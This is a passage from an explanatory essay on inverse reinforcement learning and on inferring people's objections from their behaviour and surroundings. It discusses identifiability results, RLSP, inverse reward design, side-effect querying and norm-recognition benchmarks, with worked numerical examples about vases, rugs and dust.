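The 5,000 bits are the least certain part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true split between wishes and mistakes is complicated. One reason they give is that biases are detailed. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of somebody's wishes would have to include how far each such effect distorts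 each choice. Another reason is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring wishes from behaviour.

The conjecture could be wrong. Perhaps the shortest program for Alice's behaviour already represents her wishes and her planning separately, because her brain does. Even then, the true explanation would only be about as short as the empty one, which would still be within a few bits of the minimum. The argument also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is very short, but they would already have to know that explanation.

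Looking inside a person's head might help where behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, also called Alice, who stays in against Bob with a strong hand. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that she will probably lose. An observer who could see the algorithm her brain runs could tell which, but only if they knew what its variables stood for. Working that out for a human brain is a large problem in itself. In practice, an observer could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but would then rely on assumptions about how people pursue money and love.

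### What the standard models leave open

IRL algorithms avoid the problem by assuming a planner. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out what remains uncertain under each of the three usual assumptions: that people act optimally, that they are Boltzmann-rational, or that they follow the maximum causal entropy model, which RLSP uses.

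If Alice acts optimally, her behaviour reveals her best option but little about how she ranks the others. Suppose she can cross a room along the wall, over a white rug or over the vase, and she always walks along the wall. Her behaviour fits a reward in which the rug is slightly bad and the vase terrible, or the reverse. This ambiguity matters only when the route along the wall is blocked and an observer needs to know which of the other two she would prefer.

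A Boltzmann-rational Alice makes informative mistakes. If she crosses the rug on 9% of her trips and steps on the vase on 1%, then with *β* equal to 1, stepping on the vase is worse than crossing the rug by ln 9, or about 2.2 points. Skalse and Abate prove that under this model, and under maximum causal entropy, only two kinds of change to a reward leave behaviour the same.

One is potential shaping, which attaches an arbitrary number Φ to every state and adjusts the reward for each move from *s* to *s′*:

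$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor *γ* is the share of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives one step later. Along any path, the adjustments cancel except for the one attached to the starting state, which Alice can't change. For example, suppose *γ* is 0.9 and Alice loses 1 point in every step that a vase stays broken. If she breaks it, she loses 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points in all. If Φ is −10 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is whole, the shaped reward subtracts 9 points when she breaks it and nothing afterwards. Alice would behave the same way under either reward.

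The other kind of change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. Suppose a vase sits on a high shelf that Alice can't reach, and it has a one in ten chance of falling whenever she drags a crate past. If she loses 10 points when it falls and nothing when it doesn't, she loses 1 point per trip on average. Now suppose she enjoys seeing the vase fall and gains 8 points when it does, but loses 2 points when it doesn't. Her average is 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 2, which is again −1. She would drag the crate past the shelf equally often in both cases.

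### When a harmless ambiguity stops being harmless

Neither change matters as long as the robot is in the same situation as Alice. Skalse and Abate show that under the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models, all the rewards that remain possible rank every policy in the same order, so the robot could use any of them. Under the optimal model, the remaining rewards agree on the best policy only if Alice reveals all her best actions where several are tied, and they still don't agree on the order of the other policies.

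This agreement ends when the robot is more patient than Alice. Suppose it plans with a discount factor of 0.99 and could gain 20 points by walking over the vase. If it loses 1 point for every step the vase is broken, the loss now adds up to 99 points, and the robot walks around the vase. If it instead loses 9 points once for breaking the vase, which fits Alice's behaviour equally well, it walks over the vase.

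It also ends when the robot's actions have different consequences. A heavier robot that dragged the crate past the shelf might knock the vase down nine times in ten. If Alice dislikes falling vases, each trip would lose 9 points on average. If she enjoys them, each trip would gain 7, and the robot would have a reason to go back and forth. Most people would dismiss the idea that she enjoys them, but they would rely on what they know about people, not on anything she did.

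Skalse and Abate prove that even a small difference can cause these failures. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the dynamics differ at all between the place where the robot learned the reward and the place where it uses it, some rewards that fit the evidence are at distance 1 from each other. The same is true if the discount factor differs, in any world where actions make a difference. These results describe the worst case, which the evidence cannot exclude but which may be very unlikely.

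A robot could also get the size of the inferred reward wrong. If Alice is twice as reliable as the robot assumes, the Boltzmann model makes all her preferences look twice as strong as they are. This is harmless when the robot uses her reward alone, because doubling every number doesn't change how the options rank. But RLSP adds the inferred reward to an instruction, so the error would halve the instruction's relative weight, and the robot might do nothing when Alice asked it to tidy up.

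### Small errors in the model of Alice

The robot's model of how Alice behaves has been right so far, except that it misjudged reliability in the last example. Real models are always somewhat wrong, and Skalse and Abate also determine which errors IRL tolerates.

Some of their results are encouraging. An algorithm that assumes Alice is Boltzmann-rational will still correctly identify the best policy even if her mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. By contrast, the assumption that she is perfectly optimal tolerates no error.

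Errors about patience and dynamics are more serious. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.99 and she loses 1 point per step once a vase is broken, for a total loss of 99 points. A robot that takes her discount factor to be 0.999 will spread those 99 points over a much longer future and infer a loss of only 0.1 per step. An error of less than 1% in the discount factor has produced a tenfold error in the inferred loss. In a simple room the two errors cancel if the robot also plans with 0.999, but Skalse and Abate prove that there are always cases where such errors don't cancel. However small the mismatch, no algorithm based on these models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 from the true reward. This is worrying because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and people do not seem to discount the future by a constant factor.

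Skalse and Abate also show that under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. Suppose Alice takes the wall route on 50.1% of her trips and the rug route on 49.9%. Somebody who miscounts slightly will conclude that she prefers the rug route. But as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, this happens only with people who hardly care either way. Such people are unlikely to object much to either option.

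A wrong model also produces no sign that it is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward inferred under a wrong model is still well defined, although it need not be the person's own. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, points out that a learned reward can absorb whatever the model omits, including beliefs and constraints. For example, a commuter who takes the bus every day because she has never heard of the new tram would appear to prefer the bus under a model that assumes she knows about both.

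There is some evidence that better models reduce the error. Skalse and Abate cite the experiments in *Human irrationality*, where the inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to the real one.

### People with false beliefs and temptations

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built two common human failings into their model: people can have false beliefs, and they can give in to temptations they would have rejected in advance. They begin with the example of a smoker who wants to quit. An algorithm that expects only random mistakes would see her smoke every day and infer that she wants to smoke.

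They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 today, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A naive person does not foresee this change, while a sophisticated one does and plans around it.

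In their test world, a person walks through a small town with two branches of a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café. The naive person sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid passing the doughnut shop. The program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, strength of temptation and random error, and calculates how probable each is given the observed walk.

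In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two occasions and went to the café once, by the longer route. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour makes sense if she was avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% agreed. The margin of error was seven points, so this cannot be distinguished from an even split. The result therefore shows mainly that people do not simply count choices.

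Their other experiments are more convincing. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had usually gone to the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both the doughnut and the detour. Without this background, people more often suggested that she had a false belief, for example that she was heading for a noodle shop she didn't know was closed. The program and the people ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

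This matters for objections because people often do things they would object to. If Alice is late for work most mornings and walks across her white rug in muddy shoes, a Boltzmann model would infer that she does not mind mud on the rug. A model that includes temptation might infer that she gave in to it, because she starts along the wall and turns onto the rug only at the last moment. But the program can find only the failings on its list, and Evans and colleagues excluded the perverse Alice by choosing a list without her.

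### People who are still finding out what they like

People also change their behaviour as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone discover her own preferences, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer learns how much she enjoyed each film, but the observer sees only which films she chose.

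They first assume only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her regret grows more slowly than the number of choices she makes. Her regret is the total reward she has missed by not choosing the best option from the start. If she has missed 10 points after 100 choices and 100 points after 10,000, her average regret per choice has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01.

For such a learner, the observer can find the best action by assuming that the learner likes best whatever she did last time. Someone who acted on this guess would lose in total at most one point more than the learner did. If there are several states, the observer guesses whatever the learner last did in the same state, and the extra loss is at most one point per state.

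Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer cannot in general learn anything more. Suppose the learner has four options and picks the first every time. She may value it at 1 and the others at 0, or she may value all four at 0.25. Either way she never misses reward, so she counts as a no-regret learner, and watching her longer will not show which values she holds. Whatever the observer guesses, there is a possible learner for whom the guess never gets closer to the truth.

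They get a better result by assuming that the learner is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate approaches the truth. The observer can then infer the rewards from how often she takes each action. If she learns quickly enough, the average error shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of choices. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a similar guarantee holds for predicting her behaviour and her best action.

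However, the guarantee holds only after she has taken every action at least once, and it weakens proportionally as her rarest action becomes less likely. If that action becomes a thousand times rarer, the same guarantee requires about a million times as many observations. The bound is probably loose, and a thousand times as many might be enough in practice. Even so, the method learns last about the actions people most object to, because people take those actions least often.

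### Supplying the assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring wishes is hopeless, because people do it all the time, and often agree, although the same theorem applies to them. People must therefore share assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they behave, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, so programmers could in principle give these assumptions to a machine.

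If we assume only that people usually manage to do easy things they want to do, the perverse Alice in the vase example is no longer a serious possibility. Breaking a vase takes one push, so somebody who had wanted it broken for twenty years would have broken it by now.

Habit is harder to rule out. Normally, an observer could test for it by putting the vase in Alice's usual path and seeing whether she steps around it. That test wouldn't rule out habit in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, because the habit already includes what she would do wherever the vase stood. But a "habit" that protects a vase in every possible situation looks very much like caring about it. A robot that treated it as caring would be making an assumption, though few people would dispute it.

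Other assumptions are less widely shared. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people disagreed about which of two choices was rational. This makes questions such as whether Alice regrets eating doughnuts difficult to answer, but it seems less serious for simple objections. In Lopez-Brau's experiments, for example, Tsimane' and American participants mostly agreed about what an object in a doorway meant.

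The sceptical argument therefore refutes the claim that a machine could learn wishes from behaviour alone. RLSP does not depend on that claim, because it assumes from the start that Alice behaves in a Boltzmann-like way. The more practical problem, which Skalse and Abate analyse, is that such an assumption may be slightly wrong in a way that matters.

### Does avoiding objections require the whole reward?

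A robot meant only to avoid upsetting Alice may not need to learn everything she wants. It needs to learn that she minds a broken vase more than she values a shortcut, but not exactly how much she minds it. If it did exactly what she does in every situation, it would not need a reward function. Copying her would leave her no worse off than she already is, even if she were perverse.

But copying works only while the robot has her abilities and her tasks. Once it has to do something she never does, it needs to know why she avoids the vase, and the result about no-regret learners applies. Somebody who always takes the wall route may be horrified by a broken vase or may not care at all, so her behaviour may not reveal even whether she objects. The example of the falling vase is worse, because the same behaviour fits both a strong objection and a strong liking.

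The robot could treat everything she never does as forbidden, but this would ban far too much, as constraint inference does without a stopping rule. It would also give the robot no way to choose when she has always avoided every option. With the piano against the wall, the robot has to choose between the rug and the vase, so it needs to know which she would mind more.

A better approach is to keep several explanations in play and act on all of them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to predicting AI systems: instead of settling on one account of what a system believes and wants, it asks for the whole range of actions the system might take, given that several accounts fit the evidence. For the vase, suppose that breaking it would cost the competent Alice 5 points, gain the perverse one 5, and make no difference to the one who acts from habit.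 The shortcut saves 0.1. The robot's expected gain from breaking the vase is

$$0.1 - 5\,P(\text{competent}) + 5\,P(\text{perverse})$$

If the robot thinks the competent and perverse explanations are equally likely, the last two terms cancel and it breaks the vase to save 0.1. If it thinks the competent explanation is just over two percentage points more likely, it walks around the vase. The robot can protect the vase while almost completely unsure what Alice wants, but it needs some reason other than her behaviour to think she is more likely to be competent than perverse.

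## When the state of the world misleads, and whether asking repairs it

Even if Alice is competent, her house is the result of everything that has happened in it, and only some of that happened because she wanted it. Shah's premise is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. RLSP infers what Alice wanted by comparing her house with how it would look if she didn't care, so it goes wrong when the robot misjudges what she could change, what she had time for or who else was there. Shah has listed many such cases himself.

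### Six situations in which the state misleads

A robot can infer what people want from the state of the world only if people could have changed what it sees. Nobody can move a quasar, the very bright centre of a distant galaxy. Quasars would look the same whatever people wanted, so the robot can learn nothing about human wishes from them. This lack of evidence does no harm until a machine can affect such things and assumes that people don't care about them because it has no evidence that they do, as RLSP did with the far-away vase.

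People care about air, but Shah and colleagues point out that the atmosphere contains the oxygen people need in spite of human action. RLSP assumes that people have changed their surroundings to suit themselves, which is wrong for air because people evolved to suit it. The algorithm might therefore infer that people don't care what the atmosphere contains, or even that they want more carbon dioxide in it, since they keep adding some. RLSP made the same kind of mistake when it inferred from a used battery that Alice disliked batteries. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems. An impact penalty would probably do better, because it would discourage large changes to the air regardless of what people had done to it before.

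Unfinished plans break a different assumption, that the observed state is the one Alice was aiming for. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it may infer that she wants boxes in her living room. RLSP assumes that Alice plans only up to the robot's arrival and places no value on anything later. Shah says there was no good reason for this. The team took the assumption from maximum causal entropy IRL, where it is more reasonable because the observer sees whole demonstrations. They noticed the mistake when the work was nearly done.

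As an invented example, suppose packing takes Alice 2 points of effort today, and having packed is worth 5 points to her tomorrow. If the robot's model covers only today, it includes the effort but not the benefit, so the Boltzmann formula gives a 12% chance that she would pack if she wanted to move. If she simply liked boxes, and valued them at 5 points today, the chance would be 95%. Packed boxes are then about 8 times as likely if she likes boxes as if she wants to move. If the model includes tomorrow, the chance is 95% under both explanations, and the robot can rely on its general knowledge that people move house more often than they collect boxes.

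A messy room may belong to someone who doesn't mind mess or to someone who has been too busy to tidy it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the same ambiguity in demonstrations. A person who teaches a robot arm to carry a coffee cup may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the distance was unimportant or the person wasn't paying attention to it. Their model gives every feature *f*ᵢ its own level of attention *β*ᵢ as well as a weight *θ*ᵢ, and a path *τ* has the probability

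$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, f_i(\tau)\Big)$$

The behaviour depends only on the product of attention and weight. A weight of 6 with an attention of 0.1 produces the same paths as a weight of 0.6 with full attention, and if the attention is zero, any weight fits the observed paths.

Even a robot that knows how busy Alice is can't infer everything it needs. Suppose a tidy room is worth 6 points to her, but she would lose 10 points' worth of work by spending an hour tidying. She leaves the mess, so the robot can infer only that tidiness is worth less than 10 points to her. But she may lose nothing if the robot spends the hour instead, in which case she would be glad if it tidied up.

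RLSP also assumes that only one person has been acting. Suppose Alice opens the bedroom window whenever she passes it, and her husband Ben closes it whenever he does. A robot that looks in at random moments finds the window open about half the time, as it would if only one person were acting and didn't care whether it was open. But Alice and Ben both care a lot, and each would object if the robot took the other's side.

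Finally, RLSP treats wishes as fixed for all *T* steps, but wishes change. A cot kept in good condition for three years is evidence that somebody valued it, but the child may have outgrown it last month. Looking further back provides more evidence, but more of it is about old wishes. Shah, following Stuart Armstrong, also describes human values as changeable and manipulable. This complicates inference for a robot that stays in the house, because after a month the rooms partly reflect the robot's own choices, and Alice may have got used to them.

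Some of these errors do more harm than others. A robot that wrongly infers that Alice loves her moving boxes will leave them alone until she corrects it, but a more powerful system may do irreversible damage if it wrongly infers that nobody cares about the air.

### Dust on the vase

In all six situations the robot misunderstands people or their circumstances, but a mistake about vases can be just as misleading. In Shah's example, a robot can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself, so when it finds a dusty vase, it infers that Alice actively wants the dust.

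Suppose the robot believes that vases stay clean unless somebody makes them dusty. It might then give a dusty vase a probability of 0.05 if Alice is indifferent to dust and 0.9 if she likes it. Seeing a dusty vase is then evidence that she likes dust, by a ratio of 0.9/0.05, or 18 to 1. If the robot began with even odds, it is now 95% sure that she likes dust, and it may refuse to clean the vase.

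With correct dynamics, an indifferent Alice would almost certainly have a dusty vase too. The probability of one might be 0.95 if she is indifferent and 0.98 if she likes dust. That ratio of 1.03 to 1 moves the robot's belief that she likes dust only from 50% to 51%. A clean vase would be much more informative. Its probability is 0.05 if she is indifferent and perhaps 0.7 if she likes things clean, a ratio of 14 to 1 in favour of the latter.

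Common sense offers some protection. If the robot starts out believing that only one person in a thousand likes dust, seeing one dusty vase raises that probability to just 1.8%, even with the wrong dynamics. But the wrong dynamics affect how the robot interprets every object in the house. If it treats three dusty vases as three separate pieces of evidence, the probability rises to 85%, so more observations make the robot more confident in its mistake.

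The robot could correct this particular error by watching a vase for a few weeks. Shah still considers RLSP fragile, because small errors in the dynamics, the features or the actions people could have taken lead to large errors in the inferred reward. But he thinks a reward inferred from a state may in one respect be safer to optimise, since it mostly favours leaving things alone.

### Inferred wishes against instructions

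That preference for leaving things alone becomes a problem when Alice asks for something. Shah and colleagues add her instruction, weighted by *λ*, to the inferred reward, and in some situations no value of *λ* gives good behaviour.

For example, suppose Alice asks the robot to clear the chairs from a room. Following the instruction earns 1 point, or 1.5 if the robot works quickly, which means knocking over the vase. These points are multiplied by the weight *λ*. The inferred reward takes off 1 point for each moved chair and 5 for a broken vase. With eight chairs, the robot gains *λ* − 8 by working carefully and 1.5*λ* − 13 by working quickly. It does nothing if *λ* is below 8, clears the room carefully if *λ* is between 8 and 10, and breaks the vase if *λ* is above 10. With eleven chairs, it gains *λ* − 11 by working carefully and 1.5*λ* − 16 by working quickly, so any weight large enough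 to make it move the chairs also makes it break the vase.

The trouble comes from treating the position of the chairs as something Alice wants to preserve. The split into task and frame that Shah and colleagues propose would remove it by keeping only the frame:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{frame}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

If the frame protects the vase but not the chairs, any *λ* between 0 and 10 works, however many chairs there are. They suggest finding the frame by modelling the house as the work of one person with several goals, or of several people with different goals. Weights that stay the same across goals or people would belong to the frame, and weights that vary would belong to tasks. If Alice, Ben and a lodger all avoid breaking vases but move the chairs to suit themselves, only the vase goes into the frame.

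Nobody has yet shown that this works, and it has two likely weaknesses. If Alice is the only person who minds about her grandmother's vase, the robot could mistake her objection for part of a task and discard it, because other people don't share it. The robot also has to override the frame sometimes, for instance when Alice asks it to throw the vase out.

Shah warns against using the inferred preferences as a utility function, a complete account of what is good, which the machine would maximise. One reason is that the robot infers the reward from what people managed to achieve, so it cannot do better than they did unless it also has a good model of their mistakes. His more modest aim is to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn more about preferences without giving people more work. He thinks the method could be one part of systems that follow human norms. He and his colleagues suggest that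 if the inferred reward conflicts with the instruction, the robot could tell Alice and ask her what she wants.

### Reading an instruction as evidence

The robot has to know what the instruction leaves open before it can ask a sensible question. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. The paper compares this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners usually take it to mean that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

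In their example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She tests it where there are only dirt, grass and targets, and never thinks about lava. Inverse reward design (IRD) assumes that she is more likely to choose a reward if it produces behaviour she likes in the test environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\; w^* \cdot \tilde f\big)$$

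Here *w̃* is the weights she wrote down, *w*\* is the weights she really has, and *β* is how good she is at designing rewards. *f̃* is the features the robot would accumulate on average if it followed *w̃* in the test environment. That environment had no lava, so the lava entry in *f̃* is zero, and her true weight on lava gets multiplied by zero. She would have written the same reward whatever she thinks of lava, so reading it doesn't change the robot's uncertainty about lava.

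The robot must then act on that uncertainty, which it would not do if it averaged the possible weights. Suppose it considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 on lava equally likely, and a shortcut over the lava saves 2 points. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximises the average takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot plan for the worst weight it considers possible. The shortcut is then worth −8, so the robot goes around.

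"Inverse Reward Design" (IRD) tested its method on simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The IRD robot avoided lava far better than one that took its reward literally, even when it had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

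Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid even a giant pot of gold, and they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to fixing this.

IRD also requires the environment the designer had in mind, and Alice's request to go to the purple door doesn't specify one. Shah has suggested combining the two methods, first using IRD to find the rewards that fit the designer's instructions, then using RLSP to narrow them down based on the state of the house. This is hard to test in the lava maps because they contain no trace of anyone having lived there.

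### Asking only about changes that matter

A robot can't ask Alice about every possible side effect because there are too many. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shortens the list of questions by considering only what the robot might do. It sorts features into those the robot knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The robot does not change a feature it is unsure about until somebody answers.

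In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. It could walk over a clean carpet. It could go through an open door, move one of two boxes and open a second door. Or it could take a longer way around the boxes to that second door. The building also has a third box and another door, but the robot's best plan wouldn't touch them no matter what the user permits, so it has no reason to ask about them. A feature is relevant only if, for some set of permissions, the best plan would change that feature.

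If the robot may ask the user only one question, it picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose its safe route takes 10 minutes, a route over the carpet takes 4, and a route over a rug takes 7. The robot asks about the carpet, because if the user says no, it has missed a saving of at most 3 minutes by not asking about the rug. If it asked about the rug instead and the user said no, it could have missed a saving of 6 minutes.

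In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and found them much faster. A simpler method that added features to the question greedily did nearly as well when the question covered very few carpets or almost all of them. These trials measured regret after a single question, so they do not show how many questions a robot needs.

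Two years later, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) counted the questions a robot asks when it starts with no plan it knows to be safe. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it has found a safe plan or proved that none exists.

The order of the questions affects how many the robot has to ask. Suppose both routes to the switch cross a rug, and the robot must then either move a box or open a cupboard. The rug has a 50% chance of being allowed, and the box and the cupboard have a 60% chance each. If the robot asks about the rug first, half the time the answer is no and it can stop, so it needs 1.7 questions on average. If it asks about the box first, because a yes is more likely, it needs 2.24.

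Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of choosing questions on small maps with 10 to 14 carpets. These averaged roughly 1.5 to 3 questions, compared with 10 to 14 for asking about every carpet. Their two methods came close to the best possible average and were much faster than working out the best question exactly, which took about 41 seconds each time with 14 carpets. On larger maps with 40 carpets, the averages stayed below about ten questions.

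To choose well, the robot needs to know in advance how likely each change is to be allowed, and passive observation could provide these probabilities. If the robot has seen Alice walk around the rug several times, it might lower its estimate of the chance that the rug is allowed from 50% to 10%. The average number of questions in the example then falls from 1.7 to 1.14, even though the robot still isn't certain what Alice wants.

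These results assume that the robot has a complete model of the building, that the user understands every feature, and that permission for one change reveals nothing about another. The last assumption makes the robot ask more than it needs to, because a person who minds dirt on one carpet probably minds it on all of them.

### Asking in a way that people can answer

More feedback helps training but takes more effort from people, and that effort depends on how long each answer takes as well as on the number of questions (*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot chooses both where to ask and what kind of answer to request: approval of an action, a correction, a choice between two actions, or a demonstration. It groups similar situations,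 asks more often in groups where its predictions were wrong, and weighs what it expects to learn against the effort for the person and the chance of getting an answer.

In four simulated settings, this robot caused about as much damage as the robots it was compared with, or less, but it often had to take a longer route. In a simulated city where some damage to the grass was unavoidable, its average trip cost was 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored the grass, though this varied a lot between trials. Corrections were the most informative single kind of answer, but they require someone to keep watching the robot. The people were also simulated, and their answers were always immediate and accurate.

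Merker and colleagues tested a robot that looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. The robot names the unclear feature and asks for more demonstrations. Twelve people taught a real robot arm in three ways. When the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible performance. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. These changes are small, but they suggest that simply asking people to try again may not help.

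A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), lets people choose between two movements instead of demonstrating one. The robot keeps what it learned about the features people taught well, discards what it learned about the unclear ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones don't matter. In simulation, this improved the result by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, over a standard method that relied on all the demonstrations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting.

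Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The new starting point improved the learned reward significantly. So did a short explanation of what the robot was unsure about, and the two worked best together. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer, but some participants disliked concentrating on one feature, and one participant wasn't sure how much weight to give it relative to the others. A related problem appeared in the simulations when only one feature was unclear. Answers about that feature alone improved the reward at first but then made it worse, because they gave no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

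These participants already knew the four things that mattered, such as keeping the mug away from the laptop, and the robot always named the right feature. The studies therefore show that a question about the right feature can direct a person's attention, but not that it can uncover an objection nobody had thought of. The follow-up showed the movements on a screen because a real robot could not safely perform all of them. A robot with a safety filter would show only acceptable movements, and according to research that Merker and colleagues cite, a reward learned from such examples is too high for unacceptable behaviour.

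### Which failures a question can repair

Asking works best when Alice knows the answer and the robot can't observe it. "Are these boxes staying?" resolves the case of the move, and "Would you like me to tidy up?" resolves the case of the mess, although the second question takes a little time from someone who is already busy. One question would also have saved the far-away vase.

Air is harder, because nobody would think to put it on a list of things to ask about. The relevance test of Zhang and colleagues helps, since a robot would ask about oxygen only if one of its own plans would change the amount. But the robot's model has to include that effect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that unknowingly dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model leaves out what boxes do to rugs. Such an agent would never ask about the rug. Asking about quasars is difficult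 for a different reason, which is that most people have no settled view to report.

Alice and Ben can each say what they want done with the window, which would at least reveal a conflict that the snapshots hid. The robot would still have to decide whose wish to follow, or let them decide. Zhang and colleagues mention robots that answer to several users only as future work. Answers can also go out of date when people's wishes change. If Alice says in March that the cot must stay, the robot has to decide when to ask again, and asking every week would bring back the burden that observation was supposed to remove.

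Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to asking, because an answer is behaviour too, and the robot needs assumptions about how Alice's answers relate to her wishes. In practice this is probably a smaller problem than interpreting a room, since most people answer simple questions about their own vases truthfully.

Dust is the most awkward case because a single question would reveal that Alice doesn't like it, but the robot with the wrong dynamics has little reason to ask. The methods that choose questions by how much the robot expects to learn measure this in bits, where a yes-or-no question gives one bit if both answers seem equally likely. With correct dynamics, the robot is 51% sure that Alice likes dust, so it expects to learn almost a full bit by asking. With the wrong dynamics, it is 95% sure and expects to learn only 0.3 bits. If it can ask only a few questions, it will ask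 about something else and leave the vase dusty.

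## Whether current models recognise objectionable states and avoid them

A robot built on a large pretrained model could probably recognise that dust settles by itself. The model was trained on vast records of human life, including complaints, safety warnings and advice on housework, so it may already contain much of what RLSP tries to infer from a single room. The robot could still do damage, even if it can recognise what people would object to.

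Suppose Alice asks her robot to clear the hall table. Her grandmother's vase is on it, beside a note in which Alice warns that the glue on the handle is still wet. The robot lifts the vase by the handle, and the vase falls and breaks. Perhaps the robot didn't know that Alice would mind. Perhaps it knew, but didn't foresee the fall because it never read the note. Or it may have expected the fall and used the handle anyway because that was quicker. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it matters which one accounts for current models' failures.

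### Recognising what people would mind

Early evidence suggests that a machine can learn people's preferences while learning something else. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) rewarded an agent for collecting apples in a small simulated world. If the agent took too many, a simulated human became angry and started taking them back, unless the agent switched on an electric fence at the right moment. Wichers then trained a classifier on 50 labelled examples to detect the human's mood from the activity inside the agent's neural network. Given one state in which the human was content and one in which it was not, the classifier ranked them correctly 93% of the time, compared with 80% for a classifier trained on images of the world. When the human's anger did not reduce the agent's reward, the agent's network was no more informative than the image. The agent had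 learned what the human minded because this helped it time the fence.

In more recent tests, researchers ask models directly about proper behaviour. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses short videos from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and helping conflicts with keeping a safe distance. For each of 1,853 questions, the model chooses what the camera wearer should do next from five options, chooses a reason, and marks every acceptable option. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the reason right on 53.7% of the questions, compared with 92.4% for people and 25.3% for always giving the same answer.

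Marking the acceptable options is closer to recognising objections, because the model has to rule out the unacceptable ones. People scored 85.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct list, and the best model that saw the videos scored 62.8.

Rezaei and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions. More than 70% of the errors came from poor judgement about norms, and less than 25% from misperceiving the scene. Some answers made no sense in the situation, while others prioritised the wrong norm. Wrong priorities made up a larger share of the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for the weaker GPT-4o, and a larger share still for people. The errors that better models still make may therefore be on questions that people also find hard.

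These scores are out of date, and published results for the leading models of 2026 on the full test are hard to find. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *NoRA* that people often disagree with EgoNormia's official answers, mainly because those answers give too little weight to safety and coordination. For example, the official answer for a video of somebody mowing a lawn is to rake up the clippings, although the person is still mowing.

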